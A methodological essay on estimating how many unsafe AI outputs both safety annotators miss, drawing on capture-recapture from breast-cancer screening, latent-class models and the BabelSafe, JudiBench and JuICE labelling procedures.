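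A fair comparison must also include the next-round cancers that somebody had flagged the first time. With every uncertain choice made in its favour, the formula then predicts at most about 150 shared misses. The actual total is more than three times that, although it also relies on reviewers who knew where the tumours were. According to Hovda and Tsuruda's study, a visible finding on an earlier mammogram does not necessarily mean that screening failed.

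Allowing for visibility removes most of the elevenfold gap. The formula still appears to underestimate shared misses in the Norwegian data by a factor of about two to four, unless the visible share was near the bottom of the published range.

### A second test, using better images

A trial in Oslo avoids the problem of tumours that grew later. Skaane, Østerås and colleagues (2023), in *Discordant and false-negative interpretations at digital breast tomosynthesis*, report on 24,301 women who had both two-dimensional mammograms and tomosynthesis, which gives a three-dimensional view of the breast. Four radiologists independently read each woman's examination, two using only the two-dimensional images and two using tomosynthesis. Both types of image came from the same visit, so any cancer found with tomosynthesis but missed by the other two radiologists was already present at the time.

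The two readers of the two-dimensional images both found the same 123 cancers, while one found another 23 alone and the other another 29. The formula predicts that both missed 23 × 29 / 123, or about five cancers. The tomosynthesis readers found 55 cancers that both had missed.

In a later review of the two-dimensional images, radiologists judged that nine of the 55 cancers were invisible and 19 showed only subtle, non-specific signs. They considered the other 27 suspicious enough that the original readers should have acted on them, which is about five times the predicted number. However, they classed only one of those 27 as plainly overlooked and the other 26 as showing "significant minimal signs", so the number of misses depends on how much evidence a reader should need before flagging an image.

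The formula looks better in the other direction. It predicts that both tomosynthesis readers missed about eight cancers, and the two-dimensional readers found three such cancers. Their images show less, though, so they could have missed others.

Results from England also suggest that pairs of radiologists detect fewer cancers than they would if their misses were independent. In *Modeling Radiologists’ Assessments to Explore Pairing Strategies for Optimized Double Reading*, individual radiologists detected 78.2% of cancers on average, and pairs detected 83.0% when a flag from either reader counted. With independent misses, pairs would have detected about 95%. Any cancers in the count that were invisible at screening would explain part of the difference, since neither reader could have found them.

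### Treating the truth as unknown

Capture-recapture needs somebody to confirm that the outputs found are unsafe. Latent-class models skip this step by treating the true label of every output as unknown and estimating it together with the annotators' error rates. Dawid and Skene set out a widely used version in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (1979).

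With two labels, the model estimates the share of outputs that are truly unsafe. For each annotator, it also estimates a detection rate (the share of unsafe outputs marked unsafe) and a false alarm rate (the share of safe outputs marked unsafe). The calculation can begin by treating the majority label as correct and measuring how often each annotator disagrees with it. It then uses those error rates to recalculate the probability that each output is unsafe, giving more weight to the more accurate annotators. These two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

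The standard model assumes that annotators' errors are independent once the true label is fixed. Even then, the error rates may not be identifiable, meaning that no amount of data of the kind collected would determine their values.

Factory inspection is a simple case of this problem. In *Estimating the rate of defects under imperfect sampling inspection*, Gadrich and Katriel (2017) point out that one inspector's counts are not enough to determine either how many defects exist or what share of them the inspector catches. In an invented example, an inspector who finds an average of four defects per item could be catching 40% of ten or 80% of five. Inspecting more items would make the average more precise but would not show which explanation is right.

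Gadrich and Katriel show that a second independent inspector solves this problem, even if nobody records which defects both found. Both inspectors tend to find more defects in items that contain more, and the method estimates the total number of defects from the strength of this pattern. It requires items that can have several defects, so in a safety evaluation annotators would have to count harmful passages instead of giving each output one label. It also assumes that defects are scattered at random across items (a Poisson distribution). Harmful passages probably cluster in a few outputs, which would make the method underestimate their number.

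With one safe-or-unsafe label per output, two annotators are not enough. Their two-by-two table has four cells, but the shares must add up to 100%, so it supplies only three independent numbers. The model has five unknowns: the true unsafe rate, two detection rates and two false alarm rates. The labels in the invented example (900 agreed safe, 60 agreed unsafe and 20 splits in each direction) therefore fit very different explanations:

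| Explanation | True unsafe rate | Each annotator's detection rate | Each annotator's false alarm rate | Shared misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No misses, some false alarms | 6.0% | 100% | 2.2% | 0 |
| No false alarms, independent misses | 10.7% | 75% | 0% | 7 |
| Correlated misses, as the example assumed | 10.3% | 70% | 0.8% | 18 |

The first two explanations both satisfy the independence assumption, but one implies almost twice as many unsafe outputs as the other. The adjudicator found 25 of the 40 splits unsafe and 15 safe, which rules out both explanations but does not show how many of the 900 outputs are unsafe.

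### More annotators, more populations or a dependence term

Hui and Walter showed in 1980, in *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, that two tests can be enough if researchers apply them to two populations. The populations must differ in how common the condition is, and each test must have the same error rates in both. The second population adds three more numbers but only one more unknown. Adding annotators also helps:

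| Design | Independent numbers in the labels | Unknowns if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators, one population | 3 | 5 |
| Two annotators, two populations | 6 | 6 |
| Three annotators, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four annotators, one population | 15 | 9 |

A usable answer requires as many numbers as unknowns, but that is not enough. The annotators also have to do better than chance, because the model would fit the labels equally well with "safe" and "unsafe" swapped throughout.

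If the two populations were two languages, the Hui and Walter approach would assume that annotators detect unsafe outputs equally well in both, which a multilingual evaluation needs to test. That assumption would be more plausible for outputs from a safe model and an unsafe model in the same language. But annotators may still miss a larger share of the safer model's unsafe outputs, just as people miss targets more often in visual search when the targets are rare.

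Three annotators' labels provide just enough numbers to estimate the error rates assuming independence, with none left to check that assumption. If all three find the same outputs hard, the model's estimates can be wrong without the labels showing it. Suppose each annotator flags a hard unsafe output only 10% of the time. Most of these outputs get no flags and a few get one, much like safe outputs with occasional false alarms, so the model will tend to count them as safe.

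With four annotators, the labels provide more counts than the independence model has unknowns, so researchers can test whether errors are independent and add a term that lets them coincide more often than the separate error rates predict. They still have to choose the form of that term. Errors might coincide because some outputs are hard to judge or because two annotators share a background, and models based on different explanations can fit the labels similarly well but give different error rates.

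For two annotators whose positive labels have been confirmed, a dependence term is easy to write down:

missed by both = θ × (found only by A × found only by B) / found by both

Here θ (theta) is an odds ratio, A's odds of finding an unsafe output that B found divided by A's odds of finding one that B missed. If their errors are independent, θ is 1 and the formula is ordinary capture-recapture. θ is about 7 in the invented example, 2.7 in the Norwegian comparison based on obvious interval cancers, and about 5 in the Oslo trial if the 27 cancers that warranted action count as misses.

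The labels cannot determine θ, because any value fits them equally well. Researchers would have to get θ from another source, such as reference labels for some of the agreed-safe pool. Without those, they could at least publish the estimate for several values of θ. In the invented example, values from 1 to 10 give 3 to 26 shared misses and a true unsafe rate of 8.8% to 11.1%.

### Using the estimate for safety labels

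The values of θ from breast screening do not transfer to safety evaluations. Radiologists examine images for a physical disease that a laboratory can confirm, whereas safety annotators judge text against guidelines, and even an adjudicator's decision that an output is unsafe may be open to dispute.

The direction of the error is more likely to carry over. When annotators tend to miss the same outputs, capture-recapture gives too low an estimate, so it is most useful as a rough minimum. If it suggests many shared misses, the published safety rate is probably too high. A small estimate doesn't rule out many shared misses, as the 2.6 in the invented example shows. The estimate can also be too high if the adjudicator wrongly confirms safe outputs as unsafe or if the two annotators have different blind spots.

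Safety labels are easier to check than mammograms in one respect. A tumour can grow after screening, whereas a stored output stays the same, so a later reader can judge exactly the text that the annotators saw. The reviews of interval cancers suggest that this reader should not know which outputs are under suspicion and should also read some that are known to be safe. Otherwise, it would be hard to tell whether the annotators missed real harm or the later reader had become too quick to see it.

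Safety evaluations have no equivalent of the later diagnosis. Norwegian law requires hospitals, laboratories and doctors to report every cancer to a national registry, which can match each case to the two radiologists' original scores. If two annotators mark dangerous medical advice as safe, no registry will later connect a patient's injury to that test output. Researchers will learn of the mistake only if someone reads the output again, for example in a random audit of outputs that both annotators marked safe.

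## Missed harm or a different judgement: ten annotators per item in BabelSafe

When a later reader finds an unsafe output that both annotators marked safe, the annotators may have overlooked the harm, or they may have seen it and thought it acceptable. Their labels are the same in both cases. More labels on the same output help a little, because they show how many other people also mark it safe.

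BabelSafe, a benchmark built from laws and official guidelines on AI, has ten human labels for each item in its validation sample. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ML-BENCH&GUARD*, extracted safety rules from 17 regulatory sources, such as the EU AI Act, and had language models write queries and responses that break or follow each rule. The benchmark covers 13 language settings (twelve languages, with separate sets for French in France and in Canada). Five language models judged every item against its rule, and the team kept only items on which at least four agreed, using the models' verdict as the dataset label.

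### The human check

For each language setting, the team drew 20 items at random from each of four types: seed queries, refined queries, attack-enhanced queries and responses. Seed queries are direct requests, refined queries put the same intent in professional or bureaucratic language, and attack-enhanced queries add text meant to fool a safety filter. Ten annotators whose first or primary language matched the item's read each item with its rule and answered whether it broke that rule.

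| Item type | Average agreement with the dataset label | Lowest setting | Highest setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed queries | 88.1% | 85.0% (Spanish) | 91.5% (Chinese) |
| Refined queries | 82.8% | 80.5% (Korean) | 85.5% (Chinese) |
| Attack-enhanced queries | 82.8% | 80.5% (Spanish) | 85.5% (Dutch) |
| Responses | 72.6% | 69.5% (Italian) | 75.0% (Chinese) |

Zhao and colleagues built these responses to lie near the boundary of each rule, so the figure for responses does not describe ordinary model outputs. For safe responses, they prompted the model to avoid refusing, to seem helpful at first and to steer away gradually. They used another prompt to turn an unsafe response into a safe one with the same length, tone and structure, which should make such pairs hard for people to tell apart.

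Annotators also judged each item against a specific rule, not for safety in general. They had to answer "no" if the content was unrelated to that rule, so a response that was harmful in some other way should still have received a "no". They had to choose yes or no, whereas the models could also call an item ambiguous. The instructions asked for no expertise, but some of the rules concern legal duties, such as assessing whether a product conforms to regulations.

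The majority of the ten labels matched the dataset label on 215 of 260 responses (82.7%). On the other 45, the annotators either split five to five or most of them disagreed with the dataset label.

A majority should do better than an individual, but this one improved less than it would have if disagreements were random. If every annotator had an independent 72.6% chance of matching the label on each response, the majority would have matched about 89%, or 232 responses. It matched 17 fewer, a larger shortfall than chance would normally produce. The disagreements must therefore have clustered on particular responses, but the totals don't show why. Those responses may have been hard for everyone, the models may have labelled them wrongly, or people may have read the rules differently from the models.

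Zhao and colleagues report average agreement for each language but not the ten votes on each item, so readers cannot tell whether the disputed responses cluster in some languages. The averages do not suggest that they do, since they differ by at most 5.5 percentage points on responses, and a gap of that size could easily arise by chance with only 20 responses per setting.

### What two of the ten would have missed

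Suppose that k of the ten annotators mark an output unsafe, and that an evaluation had hired only two of them, chosen at random. The chance that both mark it safe is:

chance that both say safe = C(10 − k, 2) / C(10, 2)

C(n, 2) is the number of different pairs in a group of n people, so ten people form 45 pairs. If six of them say unsafe and four say safe, the four form six pairs, so the chance that two annotators picked at random both say safe is 6 / 45, or 13.3%.

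| Annotators who say unsafe | Both of the pair say safe | The pair splits | Both say unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0% | 20.0% | 80.0% |
| 8 | 2.2% | 35.6% | 62.2% |
| 7 | 6.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |
| 6 | 13.3% | 53.3% | 33.3% |
| 5 | 22.2% | 55.6% | 22.2% |
| 3 | 46.7% | 46.7% | 6.7% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0% |

If the majority of the ten sets the reference label, an output counts as unsafe only when at least six annotators mark it unsafe. At most four can then have marked it safe, so two annotators drawn at random from the panel will both miss it at most 13.3% of the time. This ceiling follows from the arithmetic and does not measure how well the annotators read. If all ten overlook a harm, the majority label is safe and the calculation does not count a miss.

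Smaller panels make the problem worse. When two of three annotators say unsafe, only one said safe, so no pair from that panel can have missed the output together. The same is true when three of four say unsafe. A researcher who tests pairs against the majority of their own three- or four-person panel will find no shared false negatives, however badly everyone labelled. To detect them, the researcher needs a reference label from people outside the panel.

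Even without the individual votes, BabelSafe's totals limit how often two annotators could both have contradicted the dataset label. Across the 260 responses, 712 of the 2,600 human labels contradicted it. If those 712 labels were spread as evenly as the majority result allows, two random annotators would both contradict the dataset label on 6.7% of responses. If they were as concentrated as possible, the figure would be 20.6%. Both percentages include pairs who marked a safe response unsafe as well as pairs who missed an unsafe one, because the agreement figures combine the two.

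Ten votes are also only a sample of opinion. If eligible annotators were evenly divided over an output, a panel of ten would call it unsafe by majority 38% of the time, call it safe by majority 38% of the time and tie about 25% of the time. A six-to-four vote is therefore weak evidence of how a different panel would vote.

### Three ways to set the reference label

Researchers could have experts apply a written policy. The best argument for this is that anyone who disputes a label can check it against the wording of the rule. The label also does not depend on who happened to join a panel. Experts can recognise dangers that most readers cannot, such as a lethal drug dose, which remains dangerous even if ten untrained people accept it. However, a policy can omit a harm, and experts may interpret the same policy differently.

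Using the majority judgement of a wide panel makes more sense where no expert has special authority. Whether a joke humiliates people from a particular region depends largely on how listeners take it, and a policy specialist may be a poor judge of that. A wide panel also reduces the effect of individual lapses and unusually strict or lenient annotators, as long as most members read carefully and do not share a gap in knowledge. But the majority label is the same whether the vote is six to four or ten to nothing, and a small group will be outvoted even when its members are the only ones who understand an insult.

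Some researchers prefer to keep the whole distribution of judgements. On this view, if three of ten careful, informed readers find an output unsafe, the reference is "30% unsafe", and no other label is more accurate. This preserves the objections of people the output may affect most. It also lets users of the results choose their own threshold. For example, a service for children could exclude anything that even one reader in ten finds unsafe.

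A pair of annotators can still be useful under this approach. If three of ten people call an output unsafe, the average label across all 45 possible pairs is exactly 30% unsafe. Two safe labels on that output are an ordinary result of sampling, and averaging over many outputs gives a fair estimate of how often people object. Turning every split into a single final label generally biases that estimate. However, using the distribution of labels counts a careless "safe" as much as a considered one.

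Whether two annotators have both missed a harm can depend on whether their labels are checked against an expert's finding or a majority vote. Suppose an evaluation's two annotators mark two outputs safe. In the first, a model helps a landlord word an advert to deter families with children without mentioning children. An expert finds that it breaks the policy's rule on discrimination, but only three of ten annotators mark it unsafe. In the second, a model writes a joke that mocks people from a poor region. Seven of ten annotators mark it unsafe, but the expert finds no violation because here the policy covers only race, religion and sex.

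| Output | Expert applying the policy | Majority of ten | Distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landlord's advert | Unsafe, so a shared false negative | Safe, so no miss | 30% unsafe |
| Regional joke | Safe, so no miss | Unsafe, so a shared false negative | 70% unsafe |

The expert and the majority would each find one shared false negative here, but in different outputs. Two audits could therefore produce the same false omission rate with no errors in common.

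### Two radiologists with the same written rules

Experts may apply the same written rules differently. In *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models*, Wind, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) built a test of 200 multiple-choice radiology questions with 865 answer options. A board-certified radiologist with eight years of experience gave each option three yes-or-no labels. "High-risk" meant acting on the option could plausibly cause meaningful harm, delay or major mismanagement. "Unsafe" was stricter and meant the option itself supported an unsafe diagnosis, interpretation or recommendation. "Contradiction" meant the option directly contradicted a short explanation of the correct answer.

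A radiologist with six years of experience but no board certification then labelled all 865 options under the same rules without seeing the original labels. The two had discussed a few examples beforehand to confirm that the instructions were clear. The counts below follow from the percentages that Wind and colleagues published.

| Label | Board-certified radiologist | Other radiologist | Both | Kappa |
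|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 289 (33.4%) | 597 (69.0%) | 269 | 0.29 |
| Unsafe | 85 (9.8%) | 177 (20.5%) | 42 | 0.22 |
| Contradiction | 342 (39.5%) | 33 (3.8%) | 22 | 0.05 |

Wind and colleagues attribute the differences to thresholds, and the high-risk labels fit that explanation well. The board-certified radiologist flagged 289 options. The less experienced radiologist flagged 269 of those and more than twice as many options overall. Both seem to have recognised the same clear dangers, but the less experienced radiologist also applied the label to many more doubtful cases.

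A difference in caution explains the unsafe labels less well. The less experienced radiologist flagged 177 options and the board-certified radiologist flagged 85, but only 42 were flagged by both. If the less experienced radiologist had simply been more cautious, the 177 would have included nearly all of the 85. The two must also have disagreed about which options were dangerous, or one of them made mistakes. On contradictions, the less experienced radiologist, usually the more cautious of the two, flagged about a tenth as many options as the other, even though both confirmed afterwards that they had understood the rule in the same way.

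Such differences can create or remove shared false negatives without anyone overlooking anything. Suppose two annotators both label all 865 options exactly as the board-certified radiologist did. They would miss nothing by that radiologist's standard, but by the other radiologist's standard they would both miss 328 of 597 high-risk options, a shared false negative rate of 55%. Wind and colleagues used only the board-certified radiologist's labels for their main safety results, which keeps the results consistent with each other but does not show that those labels are right.

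The comparison involves only two radiologists and short answer options, so the gap may differ in size for other safety labels. But it shows that an audit should use more than one expert, or at least report how much a second expert's labels would change the result.

Replacing experts with several language models does not prevent shared mistakes. When Wind and colleagues tested groups of three models without added evidence, all three chose the same wrong option on 5.9% of questions. BabelSafe's requirement that four of five models agree should remove many isolated mistakes, but it cannot remove a mistake the models share.

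### Why people disagree about the same image

Ratings alone are rarely enough to tell whether an annotator has a different standard or has misread the content, but annotators' explanations can help. In *Just a Strange Pic*, a Google study, Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025) asked 637 people of different ages, genders and ethnicities to rate AI-generated images for harm. Each person rated about 50 of 1,000 images, shown with the prompts that had produced them. They scored from 0 to 4 how harmful they found each image and how harmful they thought others would find it, and could add a comment.

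| Group | Harm to self | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Black annotators | 1.09 | 1.23 |
| South Asian annotators | 0.94 | 1.24 |
| East Asian annotators | 0.83 | 1.12 |
| Latinx annotators | 0.81 | 1.20 |
| White annotators | 0.70 | 1.04 |
| Women | 0.98 | 1.21 |
| Men | 0.77 | 1.13 |

Every group thought the images would harm others more than themselves, but the gap was 0.34 points for White annotators and 0.14 for Black annotators. An instruction to mark "harmful" images leaves open whose harm counts, so two people who give different labels may be answering different questions.

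Wang and colleagues removed 350 images that were sexual or about gender, and women still gave higher scores than men by nearly the same amount. They got a similar result for non-White annotators after removing images about race and nationality. Something other than seeing their own group depicted must explain the differences, but they could not establish what. The differences are small averages on a five-point scale, so they cannot be used to predict how any one person will label an image.

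The 5,372 comments show several kinds of disagreement. Some annotators objected to stereotypes or disgusting details on moral grounds. Annotators tended to agree less about an image when comments appealed to care for others or to purity, a moral concern linked to disgust. These disagreements look like real differences in standards, and they are the best support for reporting a distribution of judgements.

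Other comments suggest that annotators were judging something else or had not understood the image. Some rated the prompt even though the instructions told them to prioritise the image. Nudity sometimes seemed to distract annotators from a stereotype in the same image. Annotators expressed confusion in 168 comments, and one found it "hard to tell what I'm even looking at". A rating from someone who cannot make out the image is poor evidence of their moral views.

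These comments accompanied only 16.8% of ratings, and a third of the annotators left none, so they can't be used to estimate how common each kind of disagreement was. Some comments raised real objections and others reflected plain misreadings, so it would be wrong to treat every disagreement as a mistake or every one as a valid perspective.

### Misses under every standard

Some shared false negatives are errors whichever standard researchers choose. In the clearest cases, both annotators missed harmful content that nearly everyone finds unsafe once they have read and understood it. For example, an output may open with a refusal and then give dangerous help, and both annotators may stop reading at the refusal. An expert would find that the output breaks the policy, and a panel that read to the end would call it unsafe. The two safe labels also don't belong in a distribution of judgements,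 because neither annotator judged the dangerous part.

The same reasoning applies to text beyond a length limit, a threat in a dialect that neither annotator knows and a translation that has lost a slur. It also applies to a lethal dose that both annotators read but could not recognise as lethal. In that case, a panel is a fair test only if someone tells its members what the dose would do, because ten uninformed people could otherwise outvote a pharmacist on a question of fact.

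The landlord's advert is harder to classify. If the two annotators didn't notice that the wording would keep families away, they missed the harm. If they noticed but considered it acceptable, their labels reflect a different judgement, even though an expert may still call the output unsafe. The labels alone don't show which happened, either here or with the regional joke.

Asking annotators about their labels can show whether they missed a harm or judged it differently. A researcher could show them the relevant passage, explain any unfamiliar term or fact, and ask what they understood when they first read it. Someone who says they didn't see the harm has reported a miss, whereas someone who saw it and stands by the label disagrees with the reference. Annotators may misremember why they chose a label, especially after hundreds of outputs, so it would be better to have them mark the passage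 that decided each label as they work.

An explanation can also push annotators towards the answer the researcher expects. In an earlier version of BabelSafe's human check, the instructions said some examples might come with an explanation of why the content did or did not break the rule. Annotators agreed with the dataset labels 94.3% of the time. The current instructions don't mention explanations, and average agreement across the four item types is 81.6%. The two checks used different samples and languages, so the explanations may account for little of the difference. Still, a researcher who wants to separate misses from disagreements should explain what the content means without saying which label is correct.

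## Reopening agreed labels with a model's help: JudiBench and JuICE

Researchers can ask annotators about an agreed label only if something prompts them to look at it again, and adjudicating disagreements never does.

The same is true outside safety annotation. *Counting Under Disagreement* (Koomullil, 2026) estimated how much private grant money went to US universities for research, using the short statements of purpose in donors' tax filings. Three people independently judged whether each of 651 sampled statements named research. They agreed on 499 and settled the other 152 together.

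Settling those 152 statements put research grants at $13.49 billion over five tax years, $2.20 billion more than the first reader's labels alone would have given. The 499 agreed statements kept their labels. Koomullil defines the correct label as whatever this procedure produces, so an agreed label is correct by definition, and a mistake that all three readers made cannot count as an error.

A single agreed label can have a large effect on an estimate. In 45,082 grant records worth $13.9 billion, the stated purpose was just the word "Education". All three readers decided that this did not name research, which seems right. If they had been wrong, correcting the label would have roughly doubled the estimate.

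### Discrepant analysis

In medical research, a similar procedure is called discrepant analysis. Researchers compare a new diagnostic test with an older, imperfect one, then apply a third, better test only to the samples on which the first two differ. They treat the corrected results as the truth when calculating the share of infections the new test detects.

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 samples are infected and that neither test gives false alarms:

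| Samples | Old test | New test | Third test used |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 infected | Positive | Positive | No |
| 10 infected | Positive | Negative | Yes |
| 10 infected | Negative | Positive | Yes |
| 10 infected | Negative | Negative | No |
| 900 uninfected | Negative | Negative | No |

The new test detects 80 of the 100 infections, a true detection rate of 80%. When the old test alone is the reference, the new test appears to detect 70 of 80, or 87.5%. After the third test corrects the 20 disagreements, it appears to detect 80 of 90, or 88.9%. The third test is perfect in this example, yet using it moves the estimate further from the truth, because the ten infections that both tests missed are still counted as healthy.

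Retesting only the cases where the old and new tests disagree can never make the new test look worse, because whenever the third test changes the old result, the corrected result matches the new test's. Wang and Sang rejected their higher agreement figure for the same reason.

Correcting disagreements still improves the labels themselves. In the example, it raises the number of known infections from 80 to 90. The bias arises when researchers use the partly corrected labels to grade a test that helped decide which labels to correct. In a safety evaluation, that test could be an LLM judge.

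### JudiBench: a model as a third reader

A model that labels every output separately can reopen labels on which two people agreed. *Guarding with Judgment* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used a model this way to build JudiBench and its training data. JudiBench tests models that check the safety of requests and answers, which often involve an image. Each item gets one of four labels. For an answer, "allow" means it can be published unchanged, "warn" means it needs a safe revision, "review" means someone must verify something first, and "refuse" means it contains prohibited content.

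Two annotators from a pool of five labelled each item without seeing each other's labels or any model's. A language model labelled the same items independently. An item went to adjudication if the annotators disagreed, or if they agreed but the model's label differed.

| The two annotators | Items | Sent to adjudication |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed | 4,032 | 4,032 |
| Agreed | 23,787 | 932 |
| Total | 27,819 | 4,964 |

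The model therefore reopened 3.9% of the agreed labels, which sent 23% more items to adjudication than disagreements alone would have. Reopening every agreed label would have added almost six times as many items as there were disagreements.

For each of these items, a lead adjudicator and a second language model separately proposed a resolution. The three annotators who had not labelled the item then compared the proposals, without knowing who had written which, and voted on the final label. The advantages over sending the item back to the original pair are that the voters have no earlier label to defend and cannot favour a proposal because it came from a senior colleague or a machine.

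The number of shared false negatives that this process corrected is unknown. The two annotators had agreed on "allow" for 15,344 items, but in describing the annotation, He and colleagues do not break down the 932 reopened labels by type or vote outcome. Even if all 932 were "allow" labels and the voters overturned every one, that would be 6.1% of the agreed "allow" labels.

The published totals show that at least 195 items ended up with the label "refuse" although neither annotator had chosen it. Both annotators chose "refuse" for 3,213 items and one of the two chose it for another 1,349, or 4,562 in all, but the finished dataset has 4,757 "refuse" labels. Unless labels also changed at some other stage, the voters must have settled on "refuse" for the additional items.

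Those 195 items are not necessarily shared false negatives. In some, the annotators may have disagreed, for example with "allow" against "review", and the voters chose a third label. In others, both annotators may have chosen "review", which already holds an answer back. Only a change from an agreed "allow" to "refuse" would clearly mean that both annotators had passed prohibited content, and we cannot tell from the totals whether any item changed that way.

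This trigger finds less when the model chooses "allow" too readily, because the model will then rarely disagree with two annotators who both chose it. He and colleagues found this tendency in two of the models they tested on JudiBench. In 210 cases where the risk depended on combining an image with a request, the correct label was "allow" for 119, but Qwen3-VL-4B chose it for 174 and Qwen3-VL-8B for 169. If the model that checked the annotators had the same tendency, it would have reopened too few of the agreed "allow" labels, which are where shared false negatives occur.

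The three voters on each item were the members of the five-person annotator pool who had not labelled it, and all five worked from the same rules. If all five misunderstood a rule or lacked the same local knowledge, the vote could confirm the original mistake even after the model had correctly flagged it.

### JuICE: errors that neither person had marked

*JuICE* (2026) gives a better idea of how much two people can miss. The dataset records cultural and linguistic errors in 1,050 model responses about the United States, South Korea, Indonesia and Bangladesh. In one example, a story set in Bangladesh places a character in a coffee shop, but a local reader would expect a roadside tea stall.

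Two native speakers independently marked and explained the errors in each response. Two language models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, did the same separately. Each person then checked the errors the other had marked, and both checked those the models had marked. A marked error stayed in the dataset only if everyone who checked it agreed it was an error. After marks of the same problem were merged, the dataset contained 7,470 confirmed errors.

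The human annotators marked 2.26 errors per response on average. If that is each annotator's average, and no two annotators marked the same error, they marked about 4,740 errors in total. At least 2,730 of the 7,470 confirmed errors (37%) must then have been initially marked only by a model.

This minimum assumes that every error a person marked survived the check, but some did not. Counting only those the other annotator accepted, people found about 3,600 of the confirmed errors, and only a model had marked the remaining 3,850 or so (52%). If 2.26 is instead the combined average for the pair, the model-only share rises to 76%.

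The judges' scores on the dataset suggest that the lower figure is closer to the truth. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55% of all the confirmed errors but 46% of those that people had marked. Its other published scores imply that it found about 1,530 of the errors people had marked, so people had marked about 3,300 in total, and a little over half of the 7,470 confirmed errors came only from models. This calculation is rough because one mark from a judge can match more than one error.

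Two native speakers therefore seem to have left unmarked more than half of the errors they later accepted. But this is not a shared false negative rate for safety labels, because it is a share of errors within responses, while a safety rate is a share of whole outputs. The average response has seven confirmed errors, so a pair who overlooked four of them would still have marked the response as faulty. Similarly, annotators who miss one dangerous passage can still mark the output unsafe because of another.

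The closest equivalent to a shared false negative would be a response in which neither person marked anything but both later accepted a model's finding. The averages do not show how many such responses there were. The problems also differ in severity, and an awkward phrase in a story about a holiday is much easier to overlook, or to leave unmarked as trivial, than instructions for making a weapon.

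### Different checks, different rankings

The models' contribution varied widely between countries and languages. The last column below uses the lower estimate, which treats 2.26 as the average per annotator.

| Country and language | Errors people marked per response | Confirmed errors per response | Share first marked only by a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 2.44 | 4.4 | 29% |
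| South Korea, Korean | 1.93 | 7.4 | 58% |
| South Korea, English | 2.02 | 6.7 | 51% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 3.46 | 8.2 | 40% |
| Indonesia, English | 2.02 | 6.0 | 49% |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 2.92 | 11.6 | 56% |
| Bangladesh, English | 1.00 | 5.4 | 73% |

In the first column, the English responses about Bangladesh have fewer than half as many errors as those about the United States, but they have more once the models' findings are added. People marked about 1.2 times as many errors in the Bengali responses as in those about the United States, and this ratio rises to 2.6 in the final dataset.

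The final ranking may still be wrong. Each country had different annotators, who may have had different ideas of what was worth marking, and the models may be better at finding errors in some languages than in others. *JuICE* warns against treating country-level scores as a direct comparison of how well judges understand each culture. Still, a ranking that reverses when models are used to help find errors is a poor basis for saying which language a model handles best.

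The models also tended to find different kinds of error than people did. The dataset separates surface errors, such as a spelling mistake or a false fact, from errors that take more interpretation, such as a wrong tone or an association with funerals that an outsider would not know. Interpretive errors made up 46.5% of the errors people found, 39.1% of those Gemini found and 24.0% of those GPT found. A model is therefore useful as an extra reader, because it will catch some errors that people overlook. But it helps least with harm that depends on local knowledge, which is where two annotators without that knowledge most need help.

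Models were especially poor at detecting omissions. The six best judges found only 19% to 31% of errors in which a response left out essential cultural context. Models might also miss the omission of a vital warning from an answer about medicines, although the dataset did not test that.

Adding the models' findings to the reference labels also changes the judges' scores, as in discrepant analysis. Gemini 3 Flash found 58% of all the confirmed errors but at most 48% of those that people had marked. It is closely related to one of the models that helped build the dataset, so the two may find the same errors. The errors people marked also include more of the difficult kind, which would lower any judge's score. *JuICE* publishes both figures, which at least shows readers how much the score depends on the choice of reference labels.

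The procedure reopened cases where both annotators had missed an error, but its rule for keeping errors could also discard those that only one annotator had found. Annotators rejected between 13% and 36% of the errors that the other person had marked, depending on the country and language, and no adjudicator settled those disputes.

### Whether a model's finding sways the people who check it

Each count of confirmed errors relies on the judgement of people who were shown the finding first. An initial suggestion can pull later judgements towards it, which psychologists call anchoring. The explanations in BabelSafe's earlier check may have had this effect.

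The annotators in *JuICE* accepted more of the models' findings than of each other's in every country and language:

| Country and language | Other person's findings accepted | Gemini's findings accepted | GPT's findings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, English | 64% | 84% | 86% |
| South Korea, Korean | 79% | 91% | 92% |
| South Korea, English | 82% | 91% | 91% |
| Indonesia, Indonesian | 72% | 88% | 88% |
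| Indonesia, English | 76% | 89% | 90% |
| Bangladesh, Bengali | 87% | 91% | 93% |
| Bangladesh, English | 73% | 88% | 87% |

Anchoring, the kind of error, or both could explain this. A misspelling or a false claim about a university's courses is easy to confirm, and models found proportionally more errors of that kind. The gap is widest for the United States, where 69.7% of the errors people found required interpretation, and narrowest for Bengali, where 36.1% did. We would expect that pattern if people mainly disagreed over interpretation, but it doesn't rule out anchoring.

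The effect of anchoring depends on how often annotators would accept a false finding. Suppose they accept 95% of genuine findings and 90% of all findings. If they accept 20% of false ones, only about 1.5% of the accepted findings are false. If they accept 80% of false ones, about 30% are false. The overall acceptance rate is the same in both cases, so it cannot show which is closer to the truth.

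Requiring two people to accept each finding helps less than it seems to. An explanation convincing enough to mislead one annotator will probably mislead the other, so their mistakes are correlated. When both are misled, they confirm harm that is not there, which is a shared false positive rather than a shared false negative.

Annotators may also resist a model's finding. In *JuICE*, the people who checked the findings had missed them when labelling, so accepting one could mean admitting an oversight. JudiBench avoids this because its voters had not labelled the item. Hiding who wrote each proposal should also reduce deference, although voters might recognise a model's style. Voters still chose between proposals written by others, which could discourage them from reaching their own conclusions.

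A more direct test would mix false findings with the real ones and count how many of the false ones annotators accept. The false findings would need explanations as fluent as the others, or annotators would learn to spot them. Annotators could also label the flagged passage before they see the model's explanation, which would make it possible to count how many change their label afterwards.

He and colleagues took the second precaution further when they checked an LLM judge on 150 answers. Two people labelled the answers without seeing the judge's labels, so anchoring cannot explain their agreement with the judge, which ranged from 80% to 92% depending on the benchmark and the number of categories.

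### Models that make the same mistakes

Models often make related mistakes, so using several instead of one to reopen agreed labels may still miss many of the wrong ones.

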